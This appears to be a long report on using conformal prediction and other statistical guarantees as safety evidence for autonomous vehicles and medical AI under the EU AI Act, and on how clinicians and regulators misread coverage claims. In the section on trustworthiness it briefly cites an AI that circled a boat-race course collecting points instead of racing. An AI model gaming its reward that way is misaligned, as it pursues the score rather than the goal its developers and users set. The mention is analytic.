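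Scenario-based testing concentrates on the situations where crashes are likely. The manufacturer simulates many versions of each situation and weights the failure rates by how often the situations occur:

crash rate per mile = Σ (occurrences of a scenario per mile × chance of a crash in that scenario).

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once every 1,000 miles. If the system avoids a crash in all of 10,000 simulated cut-ins, drawn at random from a realistic distribution, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on its crash rate in cut-ins, or one such crash every 3.3 million miles. A car would have to cover about ten million miles in ordinary driving to encounter as many cut-ins.

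The limit's accuracy depends on the simulator and the weights. In a city where dangerous cut-ins happen five times as often, the limit on the crash rate is five times as high. Situations missing from the list add nothing to the sum, however dangerous they are. The JRC notes that detailed accident data for the intended conditions are hard to obtain and recommends combining the statistics with qualitative arguments.

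### Planning around predicted paths

Conformal prediction can also help a vehicle decide where to drive. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023), by Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, uses it to keep a car away from pedestrians.

1. Record the paths of pedestrians for a calibration set.
2. For each future time step, measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions in the calibration paths.
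3. Use the ordinary conformal rule to turn these distances into a radius for each step.
4. Draw a circle of that radius around each new predicted position, and choose a route that stays outside the circles.

If all the circles contain the pedestrians and the planner can always find a route, the car does not collide with them. The researchers tested the method at a crowded intersection in CARLA, a driving simulator.

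The circles must hold at every step, so the method divides the permitted error among the steps. For 95% safety over 20 steps, each step needs 99.75% coverage, which requires at least 399 calibration paths. A later method from some of the same researchers gives each path one combined score, like the score for a whole drive, so it needs only the usual minimum of 19 paths for a 95% target.

If a car crosses one intersection per mile, a 95% guarantee would permit five unsafe crossings every 100 miles. Limiting unsafe crossings to one in a million would require about 20 million calibration paths under the 20-step rule. A cautious car may do much better than its guarantee, but the manufacturer would need other evidence to prove it.

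In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrated a driver warning system so that, on average, it would miss at most a chosen share ε of unsafe situations. The method needs as few as 1/ε examples of unsafe situations, or about 20 for a 5% limit. In their experiments, the share of missed dangers stayed within the limit and false alarms were rare. The guarantee limits how often the system fails to warn, but not how often drivers ignore a warning or receive it too late.

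### When other drivers react

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's behaviour doesn't change how pedestrians move. The assumption may be nearly true for someone crossing far ahead, but it fails when a car merges into traffic, because merging works only if other drivers respond.

Suppose the manufacturer collected its calibration data with a planner that merged only into large gaps. The drivers behind kept a steady speed, and 95% of predictions two seconds ahead were within 1.5 metres of the car's actual position. The manufacturer then releases a planner that merges into smaller gaps. If a driver behind responds by accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, after two seconds his car is 2 metres closer than predicted. If he brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it is 6 metres further back. Both positions are outside the region that was supposed to contain the car, because the new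 planner has changed how the drivers behind respond while the prediction model and the radius have stayed the same.

Replaying old recordings doesn't reveal this problem. The JRC describes running new software against complete logs of earlier trips to estimate how many collisions it would have had. The other vehicles in a log keep following their recorded paths whatever the new software does, unless the simulator includes a model of how people react, and that model needs its own validation.

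Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues propose a correction in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2025). They collect data with the current planner, calculate the usual radius, and enlarge it before each update according to how much the update could change other people's behaviour. This restores a guarantee if the manufacturer knows a limit on how strongly people react. The researchers demonstrated the method in a two-dimensional simulation of a car and a pedestrian, which is much simpler than city traffic.

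When a product is ready for approval, the manufacturer can freeze the planner and calibrate on complete drives made with it. The recordings then include other drivers' reactions to that software. The assessor should check that the planner in the file is the one that produced the data. Reactions may change once such vehicles are common, for instance if people learn that the cars always give way.

### A place in the safety case

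A guarantee is most useful near the bottom of a safety case, where it can support a specific claim about a component. The table shows how this might work for a vehicle that detects pedestrians and plans around them.

| Claim | What a guarantee can contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector rarely loses a pedestrian for long enough to matter | A limit on the share of drives or encounters with such a loss | Representative drives, and separate results for darkness, rain and children |
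| Predicted positions are accurate enough for planning | A radius that contains the true positions at a stated rate | Calibration data from the same planner, with other road users reacting |
| The camera and the scanner rarely fail together | A limit on joint failures, if the manufacturer tested both sensors on the same cases | An analysis of shared causes, such as weather |
| The vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Indirect support through the claims above | Scenario tests, road mileage, analysis of hardware faults, and monitoring in use |

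This division depends on having components to test. Some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has asked the UN working group to consider whether these systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach a decision or to find the cause of an accident. Such a system may not produce a separate list of pedestrians to which a perception guarantee could apply. The manufacturer would then have to calibrate another output, such as the planned path, or measure the driving itself.

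For the detector calibrated on 200 drives, an assessor could accept this statement: "We are 95% confident that, in at least 95% of drives like those recorded, the detector misses no pedestrian within 50 metres in any frame." The file would have to show that the drives were independent and representative, and that the count included pedestrians the software never detected.

The assessor should not accept the same evidence for the claim that the vehicle is safe on 95% of drives. A vehicle can detect every pedestrian and still brake too late or misjudge a lorry, and it can miss a pedestrian on the far pavement without endangering anyone. Even if the claim were true, a vehicle that had an accident on one drive in 20 would be far more dangerous than an ordinary human driver.

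## What a guarantee can support under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers products as different as lesion classifiers and exam-marking software, and it sets no maximum error rate for any of them. It also offers no benchmark like the competent and careful driver that vehicle regulators can use to judge a car. Several of its articles nevertheless require evidence that a statistical guarantee could partly supply.

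### Which products the Act covers, and when

The Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that generally count as high-risk, such as marking exams, screening job applicants and assessing whether someone can repay a loan. Annex I lists EU product laws. AI that is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is also high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

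Medical devices fall under Section A of Annex I, so the Act's requirements apply to them directly. Vehicles fall under Section B, where only a handful of provisions apply, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act. Most of those provisions require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under vehicle law. Coverage evidence for a pedestrian detector therefore belongs in the type-approval file. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B and allows member states to permit real-world trials that check Section B products against the Act's requirements.

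The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amending regulation gives the late arrival of standards and national authorities as the reason for the delay. It is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Accounts of when the EU adopted it differ, probably because Parliament and the Council each approved it in June.

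A system whose type and model were on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the maker of the example device sells its first unit in July 2028 and does not change the design, it may never need to show an AI Act file to a private clinic's assessor, though medical device law would still apply.

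### Testing against limits set in advance

Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a statistical guarantee. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider (whoever develops a system and sells it under its own name) must test the system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but the natural reading is a limit on performance, such as a maximum miss rate, rather than the score at which software drops a diagnosis from its list.

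The provider of the example device could meet the requirement with a plan like this: "The software omits the correct diagnosis for at most 5% of malignant lesions. We will test it on 181 new cancers and accept at most four omissions, which gives 95% confidence." The plan includes a metric, a limit and a pass/fail rule. The provider should date it before anyone opens the test data.

A 95% coverage target alone is a much weaker answer. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable. Leaving melanoma off a list is one hazard. Listing it for a harmless mole is another, because it may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overall coverage counts omitted melanomas and omitted moles together and ignores false alarms. The provider therefore needs a separate limit for each serious hazard, and the plan should state the confidence that all the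 limits hold at once.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A guarantee can limit how often the list omits a cancer, but the probability of harm also depends on whether doctors catch the omission. Suppose the device omits 5% of cancers, and doctors who examine those lesions still order a biopsy for 60% of them. Then 2% of all cancers go without a biopsy. The provider needs a study with doctors to establish the 60% figure, and medical evidence on how a delayed diagnosis affects patients.

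### Is a calibration set training, validation or testing data?

The Act has no category for calibration data. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page distinguish three uses:

- training data fit the system's learnable parameters;
- validation data serve to evaluate the trained system and to tune its "non-learnable parameters" and its learning process;
- testing data provide an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before sale.

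Calibration cases best fit the definition of validation data, because the provider uses them to set a threshold after training the model. Someone could argue that they are training data, since the software computes the threshold from them and the threshold is therefore learned. The classification makes little difference, because Article 10 sets the same quality criteria for training, validation and testing data.

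Much more importantly, calibration cases are not testing data. The calibration rule fixes the number of misses in advance, at 49 for the example device, so the count can't be used to confirm anything about the model.

A provider with a calibration-conditional guarantee still needs a test set, even though the guarantee itself does not require one. The guarantee assumes that the software is correct and that new patients resemble the calibration cases, and an independent evaluation is meant to check such assumptions. The provider should therefore plan for both a calibration set and a test set from the start. If it has 240 cancers that it did not use to develop the model, it could calibrate on 59 and keep 181 for the test described above.

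Under the Act, a validation set may be part of the training set, but the guarantee from split conformal prediction fails if the model has learned from the calibration cases. A file can therefore use the term "validation data" correctly and still describe a calibration that has no guarantee. The assessor should ask whether the model had any access to the calibration cases.

### Representative data

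Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and statistically appropriate for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires. These requirements are close to the exchangeability assumption, and good evidence that the data meet one will usually help show that they meet the other.

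However, the Act lets a provider meet these criteria with a combination of data sets, whereas a conformal guarantee requires the calibration set itself to be representative. Suppose the training set has 20,000 images from ten countries and the calibration set has 1,000 from a single hospital. The combined collection may well look representative, since less than 5% of it comes from that hospital. But the threshold depends only on the 1,000 calibration images, so the guarantee covers only patients like that hospital's.

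The provider must also record its assumptions about what the data measure and represent. For the example device, the central assumption is that a new patient at any clinic that buys the device is like another random draw from the 1,000 calibration cases. There is good reason to ask providers to sign a statement of this assumption, because few would be comfortable doing so. The same part of the file should list known gaps, including that only 12 calibration cases came from patients with dark skin.

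To measure coverage by ethnic group, a provider has to know each person's group. A new Article 4a allows providers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if other data would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and they must not give other parties access. An assessor may therefore be unable to repeat the analysis later. The provider should keep counts of cases and misses for each group, which identify nobody if the groups are large enough.

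### Accuracy in the instructions for use

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't say how to measure accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider may therefore choose coverage as one of its metrics, but it shouldn't call a device with 95% coverage "95% accurate", because most readers would think the device gives a single answer that is right 95% of the time.

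The declaration also needs to state how wide the ranges are and how coverage varies between groups. Suppose exam-marking software gives each essay a range of marks out of 100, and the range contains the human examiner's mark 90% of the time. A school can use a range six marks wide to find essays that need a second reading, but a range 40 marks wide is almost useless, even with the same coverage. Coverage could also be far below 90% for some candidates, such as those with dyslexia.

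Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy that users can expect, the accuracy against which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also give performance for specific groups and explain how to interpret the output. For the exam software, the instructions could include the typical width of the range, separate coverage for dyslexic candidates, and a warning about essay questions that did not appear in the calibration data.

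The Act's preamble urges providers to communicate performance in a way that is "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*. A recital helps to interpret the law but creates no duty. This one still gives an assessor a reason to object when a provider presents a claim that is true on average across calibrations as a promise about the product.

### Who checks the claim

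The assessor's identity depends on Article 43.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, or the provider itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as exam marking and recruitment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
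| Medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and machinery in Section B of Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | When that law adopts equivalent requirements |

Under Annex VI, the provider assesses its own compliance by verifying its quality management system, examining its technical documentation and confirming that development followed that documentation. For exam-marking software, this means schools can start using the product before anyone outside the company has seen the coverage calculation. Because the company's own reviewer is the only assessor, that reviewer should not be the person who chose the threshold.

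Under Annex VII, a notified body may obtain the training, validation and testing data where it needs them, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. The European Parliament and Council kept these powers in the amended procedure for Section A products, so they will apply to the example device. A notified body could request the 1,000 calibration scores, then sort them and confirm the 951st in a few minutes. Testing the device on new cancers would take much longer but reveal more.

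Notified bodies that already work under medical device law may assess compliance with the AI requirements if the authorities have checked their relevant competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Annex IV sets the contents of the technical documentation. A guarantee is relevant to these parts:

- the design choices and assumptions, which should include the score and the calibration rule;
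- the validation and testing procedures, with the metrics, a description of the data, and dated and signed test reports;
- the reasons why the performance metrics suit the system, for instance why the provider reports coverage as well as sensitivity;
- the limits of the system's performance, including its accuracy for specific groups.

Smaller companies will be able to submit a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The documentation must still demonstrate compliance, so using the simplified form does not excuse a missing test.

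### The standards that exist

EN 18286, a published European standard on quality management for the AI Act, covers a company's procedures, such as how it controls data and approves changes. A company can follow every procedure and still make a device that misses too many cancers, so compliance with EN 18286 is not evidence for a coverage claim. Compliance does make the dates and records in the file more credible.

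The European standards on accuracy and robustness are still in development. A provider of biometric software can't choose self-assessment until there are harmonised standards or common specifications for it to apply. Some product laws in Section A also let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but for a product containing AI, it may do so only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

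Two other documents deal with uncertainty directly. DIN SPEC 92005, which the German standards institute DIN published in 2024, gives terms, guidance and requirements for quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. ISO/IEC TS 25223 is an international project for a technical specification on the same subject. Both can help an assessor judge whether a provider chose a suitable method and reported it properly, but they don't settle how much uncertainty patients should have to accept. Neither is a harmonised European standard, so following them creates no presumption of conformity. A DIN SPEC also requires less consensus than a full German standard.

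### A proposal for a fixed failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, published in April 2026, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose to fill that gap by separating the choice of an acceptable error rate from the measurement of a system's actual error rate. First, a public authority sets a maximum failure probability and defines the range of inputs for which it must hold. The provider then uses a statistical test to show that its system's failure probability is below that maximum.

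They compare the first step with a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society tolerates in exchange for mobility. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Setting the number publicly would let everyone see how much risk a certificate allows, and would make the certificate falsifiable, because anyone with access to the system could repeat the test against the same limit.

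For the second step, they use two existing tools that need no access to the inside of the model. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) examines one input at a time:

1. Take an input that the system classifies correctly and make many randomly disturbed copies of it, within a set limit on the size of the disturbance.
2. Run the system on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
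3. Test whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and test again.
4. Fit a normal curve and calculate how much of it lies above the confidence level that counts as a failure.

A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of correctly classified inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians. It averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

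The worked case is a camera system for automatic emergency braking, with the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operational hour. Levy and Perl divide this allowance among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise:

total failure rate ≈ Σ (how often the condition occurs × chance of failure in that condition) ≤ 10⁻⁹.

The paper gives no figures for the individual conditions, but invented ones can show how the budget works. Noise is always present, so its weight is 1, and it might receive a limit of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If glare has a weight of 0.1 and scratches 0.01, their limits could be 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplied by their weights, the three limits add up to 10⁻⁹. The paper calls the case a proof of concept and reports no measured failure rate for any braking system.

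### Where the one in a billion comes from

RoMA can produce extremely small probabilities from small samples because it assumes a normal curve. Suppose it makes 1,000 disturbed copies of an image. Across these copies, the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a copy counts as a failure if that confidence reaches 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so RoMA would give a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, the share of a normal curve's area beyond that point.

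By the rule of three, 1,000 copies without a failure support an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, which is three million times the reported rate of one in a billion. The difference comes entirely from assuming a normal distribution. The normality test can't justify that assumption, because 1,000 values contain almost no information about events that happen once in a billion. If one copy in 10,000 triggered a fault in the network, there would be a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 copies triggered it. The data could then pass the normality test even though the true failure rate was 100,000 times the reported one.

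The method is not distribution-free because it depends on normality, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. They report that scores from language models often fail the normality test when the disturbance consists of random typing errors, even after transformation. In one such experiment, the estimates were still close to the truth, at 94.44% against 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is impressively small for a rate near 94%, but it is 1.7 million times the braking limit.

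When the scores fail the test for normality, the paper suggests either counting failures exhaustively, which is feasible only for small problems, or narrowing the range of inputs until the scores look normal. Narrowing the range conflicts with the first step of the proposal, in which the authority fixes it in advance. The provider would have to label the excluded inputs as uncertified, and those may be the ones that cause accidents.

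The margin of error creates a further difficulty. For Hoeffding's inequality to give a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the number of independent images must be at least

ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

A camera taking ten images a second would need about seven billion years to collect enough images. With a more realistic 10,000 images, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so no certificate could guarantee a failure rate below 1.5%, even if every estimate were zero. The limit is also per hour of driving, whereas the tools measure failures per disturbed image, and the camera takes 36,000 images an hour.

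Even a perfect calculation would not measure what a vehicle assessor needs to know. Because gRoMA starts from images that the system classifies correctly, a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary, undisturbed images could still pass. Randomly disturbing a clear picture is also a poor test of whether the system would detect a child running out at dusk. *Bounding the Black Box* itself excludes unfamiliar inputs, fairness and deliberate attacks from the certificate.

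The first step of the proposal doesn't depend on RoMA. An authority could set a maximum miss rate for melanoma, and the provider could test against it with an exact binomial bound on representative patients. That bound doesn't assume a normal distribution. It can't establish a miss rate as low as one in a billion with any practical sample size, and it is better to state that limit plainly in the certificate.

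### Conformal prediction as evidence of trustworthiness

Bellotti and Zhao argue that conformal prediction can support trustworthy AI well beyond its basic coverage guarantee. Their essay ends with a table that matches risks to tools. The version below adds the parts of the AI Act most relevant to each risk.

| Risk | What Bellotti and Zhao list as a remedy | Relevant part of the Act |
|---|---|---|
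| Unreliable confidence figures | The coverage guarantee | Articles 13 and 15 |
| New data that differ from the old | Tests for a breach of exchangeability | Articles 10 and 15 |
| Unusual individual cases | Scores that flag anomalies | Article 15 |
| Worse performance for some groups | Calibration by group, or approximations to it | Articles 10 and 13 |
| Users who trust the system too much or too little | Reliable prediction sets | Article 14, on human oversight |
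| Ethics, law and accountability | Uncertainty figures for reports | Articles 11 and 13 |
| Predictions biased against a group | None | Article 10 |
| An objective that differs from the real goal | None | Article 9 |
| Security and privacy | None | Article 15 and data protection law |

Some of these remedies are much better supported than others. The coverage guarantee is a theorem that holds if the data are exchangeable. The remedy for unusual cases partly assumes that they will produce long lists, and the kidney disease study showed that they may not. Providers have to test on users whether prediction sets lead people to trust a system the right amount.

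The empty cells matter as much to an assessor. Bellotti and Zhao recall that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that gave women lower scores. Suppose similar software predicts whether a manager would invite an applicant to an interview, and the managers in the calibration data favoured men. The software could have 95% coverage of the managers' decisions for both women and men and still reproduce the managers' bias. Calibrating by group would not help, because the recorded decisions are themselves unfair.

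Misaligned objectives cause a similar problem. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled to collect points, because its developers had rewarded the score. A guarantee about how well a system predicts the wrong quantity is of little use, however tight it is. Bellotti and Zhao expect better task specification to address this risk, and computer security to address attacks and leaks.

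Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist inputs designed to make them fail. An attacker picks inputs that differ from the calibration cases in some way that matters, so the ordinary guarantee does not apply to them. The essay's introduction also lists broad social consequences, such as lost jobs, that do not appear in its table. A provider that cites conformal prediction as proof of "trustworthy AI" should therefore say which of these risks it means and supply other evidence for the rest.

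### Who should set the acceptable error level

Conformal prediction and every other test in this area take the error rate as an input, so somebody has to decide, for example, that missing 5% of cancers is acceptable and missing 6% is not. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment, which in practice leaves the first decision to the provider.

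The provider knows the product best but benefits from a lenient limit, which allows shorter lists and a smaller test. A company with only 29 cancers for testing can't support a limit below about 10%, so it may argue that 10% is clinically reasonable. A notified body can object, but different notified bodies may accept different limits, and providers can choose among them.

Levy and Perl are right that the decision belongs to a public authority, because it determines how many patients bear which harm, and those patients have no say in a company's test plan. They want the public to deliberate first, and bodies such as ISO and IEEE to then turn the agreed values into standards. They also concede that many uses of AI have neither an accident record nor a social consensus from which to derive a number.

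A single limit would also be a mistake. If an authority limited only missed melanomas, a provider could comply by listing melanoma as a possible diagnosis for every patient. The rule needs a maximum miss rate, a maximum false-alarm rate, a confidence level and a description of the patients, and these should differ between a family doctor's practice and a referral clinic. Where harmonised standards are lacking, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which would be a suitable place to set such limits for the most dangerous uses. Clinicians and patients should help set the limits. Standards committees can then specify how to measure performance, and providers can promise stricter limits.

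No authority has yet set such limits under the Act, so for now the assessor has to examine the provider's choice. In the file, the provider should derive the limit from the harm an error causes and from how well people perform without the device. In the invented reader study, doctors working alone missed 16% of cancers, which is a more useful starting point than a round number. The assessor should reject a limit chosen only because the available sample could support it.

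## Find out how non-experts will read the claim

Doctors, hospital buyers, patients and judges will see the claim on the label but not the evidence behind it. If they think "guaranteed 95% coverage" promises more than it does, a true claim can still lead to a missed cancer. The assessor should therefore check both whether the wording is correct and what readers conclude from it.

| Likely misreading of "guaranteed 95% coverage" | Correct reading |
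|---|---|
| "I can be 95% sure that this patient's diagnosis is on the list." | The figure describes the procedure over many patients. The chance is higher for some lists and lower for others. |
| "The software is 95% accurate." | A list of five diagnoses counts as a success if any one of them is right. |
| "It works 95% of the time for every group." | The figure is an average. A device that missed almost every cancer could still reach it. |
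| "It will reach 95% at our hospital." | It applies to patients like those in the calibration set. |
| "It is safe." | Coverage ignores false alarms and what doctors do with the list. |
| "The regulator has confirmed that it is 95% accurate." | The regulator judged whether the evidence met the legal tests, which rarely contain a number. For some products under the AI Act, nobody outside the company checks the figure before sale. |

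Even "this device covers 95% of patients" goes too far, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibrations.

### Specialists misread similar claims

Nobody appears to have tested how regulators read conformal guarantees. The closest evidence is about confidence intervals, where the percentage also describes how often a method succeeds rather than how likely one particular result is to be right.

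In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) asked psychology researchers and students to mark six statements about an invented experiment as true or false. The experiment gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and all six statements were false. The 118 researchers accepted 3.45 of them on average, and the 442 first-year students, who had never taken a class in statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and 59% agreed that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, which is the first misreading in the table applied to a mean instead of a patient.

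García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that the survey may have produced its result by including no true statements, and that some of the "false" statements are acceptable under one of two interpretations of an interval. But ambiguity can't explain everything. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* points out, in reply to other critics, that many people also accepted a statement that makes no sense. This included 58% of the researchers, who agreed that if the professor repeated the experiment, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases. The true mean doesn't change between experiments, so it is either always in that range or never.

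One of the disputed statements begins "We can be 95% confident", which is how manufacturers normally present a statistical limit. Statisticians use the phrase to mean that the method succeeds 95% of the time. A doctor who doesn't know this will probably think the claim has a 95% chance of being true, so a label needs a clearer explanation.

Clinicians do no better than psychologists. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In the studies of American medical residents, plastic surgery residents and nursing teachers, 12% to 46% of answers about confidence intervals were correct. Experience did not consistently help. Researchers also tended to believe that about 95% of repeat experiments would give a mean inside the original interval, when the true figure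 is about 83%. A hospital that expects its next 100 patients to match the coverage on the label would make a similar mistake.

The review excluded studies of laypeople and lists no judges or regulators among its study populations. An assessor shouldn't assume, without evidence, that officials read these claims better than doctors and researchers do.

Even papers about conformal prediction encourage the first misreading. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that applied researchers sometimes describe ordinary coverage as "personalized" uncertainty. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a paper on lung cancer treatment, presents conformal prediction as a way to show how confident to be in a prediction for an individual patient. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable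 and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) gives "left kidney or spleen" as an example of a set guaranteed to contain the true label with 90% probability. However, it also reports that a standard version of the method had too little coverage in some groups of images.

### Prediction sets can improve decisions

People may still make better decisions with a list whose guarantee they misunderstand. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a randomised trial with 450 people. This trial is separate from the experiment on demographic groups described earlier. Each person did one of three tasks, either with no help, with the model's three most likely answers, or with a conformal prediction set. The two kinds of list had about the same coverage, and participants knew what it was.

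The table gives the improvement in accuracy as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Values around 0.5 are usually called medium and values around 0.8 large.

| Task | Average size of conformal set | Improvement over no help | Improvement over three fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
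| Emotions in online comments | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in sentences | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All these differences were statistically significant. In the emotion task, for instance, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those with three fixed answers. But the model's own top answer was more accurate than people with conformal sets in two of the three tasks. In the photograph task, people tended to do worse with the sets than without help on the kinds of object the model recognised badly. A doctor may likewise do worse with the example device than without it on the kinds of lesion for which it performs poorly.

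*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a harder problem, with 1,000 possible labels. The 600 participants received either no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. The top answer and the top ten came with the model's confidence scores. Each person labelled 16 images, 12 of which had artificial blur, snow or frost. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets.

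On difficult unaltered images, people were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged about eight labels and 53% of the time when the sets averaged about 51. When people with conformal sets got an unaltered image wrong, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

The altered images show how people cope with one kind of distribution shift. On easy altered images, people were less accurate with conformal sets than with either of the other two aids, scoring 79.5% compared with 89.6% with a single answer. On difficult ones, they were more accurate with conformal sets than with the other aids, but not always more accurate than with no help.

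| Difficult altered images | No help | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets, about 30 labels on average | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets, about 91 labels on average | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

This is weaker evidence about shift than it seems, because the participants never faced a collapse in coverage like the one in the kidney disease study. The sets grew so much on the difficult altered images that 90% of the sets still contained the right label. Zhang and colleagues leave experiments with disrupted coverage to future work.

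### Should the software restrict the doctor to the list?

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. One version of their system made people choose from the prediction set, while another also let them pick "Other" and answer freely. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Across the useful range of coverage targets, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, which suggests they were poor at judging when to depart from it.

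The restriction causes errors that average accuracy does not show. Suppose the example device's list omits the true diagnosis for 49 of 1,000 patients, and doctors working alone would have got 30 of those 49 right. Forcing them to choose from the list would turn all 30 correct diagnoses into errors, however many others it improved. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to limit how often this happens and reports a trade-off between accuracy and harm. The AI Act also requires that human overseers of a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output, which is hard to reconcile with a forced choice.

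### Better decisions without better understanding

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. This match doesn't show that people knew which sets to distrust. If 80 of 1,000 sets were wrong and someone rejected 80 at random, the overall rate would match perfectly, but only about six of the rejected sets would be wrong. Participants could also learn how reliable the sets were because they saw the correct answer after each choice, whereas doctors seldom get feedback so quickly.

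Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to keep their aid for another round. Those with conformal sets offered $1.78 on average, although the sets had raised earnings by only about $1. People with the other aids overvalued them by similar amounts.

A list also doesn't show which diagnosis is more likely. Hullman and colleagues describe a reader who treats every item on a list as equally likely. That reader would take "naevus or melanoma" to mean a 50% chance of melanoma. In the invented test of the example device, 620 lists included a malignant diagnosis, but only 50 of those lesions, about 8%, were malignant. Hullman and colleagues also cite interviews in which clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out dangerous conditions. The example device's test results don't support that use.

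The experiments above used online volunteers, and researchers who build medical systems often haven't tested them with doctors. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025), for example, lists a study with radiologists as future work. Two experiments in which clinicians received other kinds of AI advice suggest what might go wrong.

- *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with advice from a language model. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. The word "guaranteed" might have the same effect as a citation, though nobody appears to have tested this.
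- *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians and withheld the AI predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. This reduced the harm from relying too much on the software but increased the number of missed diagnoses. Perhaps some clinicians took the software's silence as reassurance, which would also be a danger with empty lists and abstentions.

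### A specimen of overclaiming

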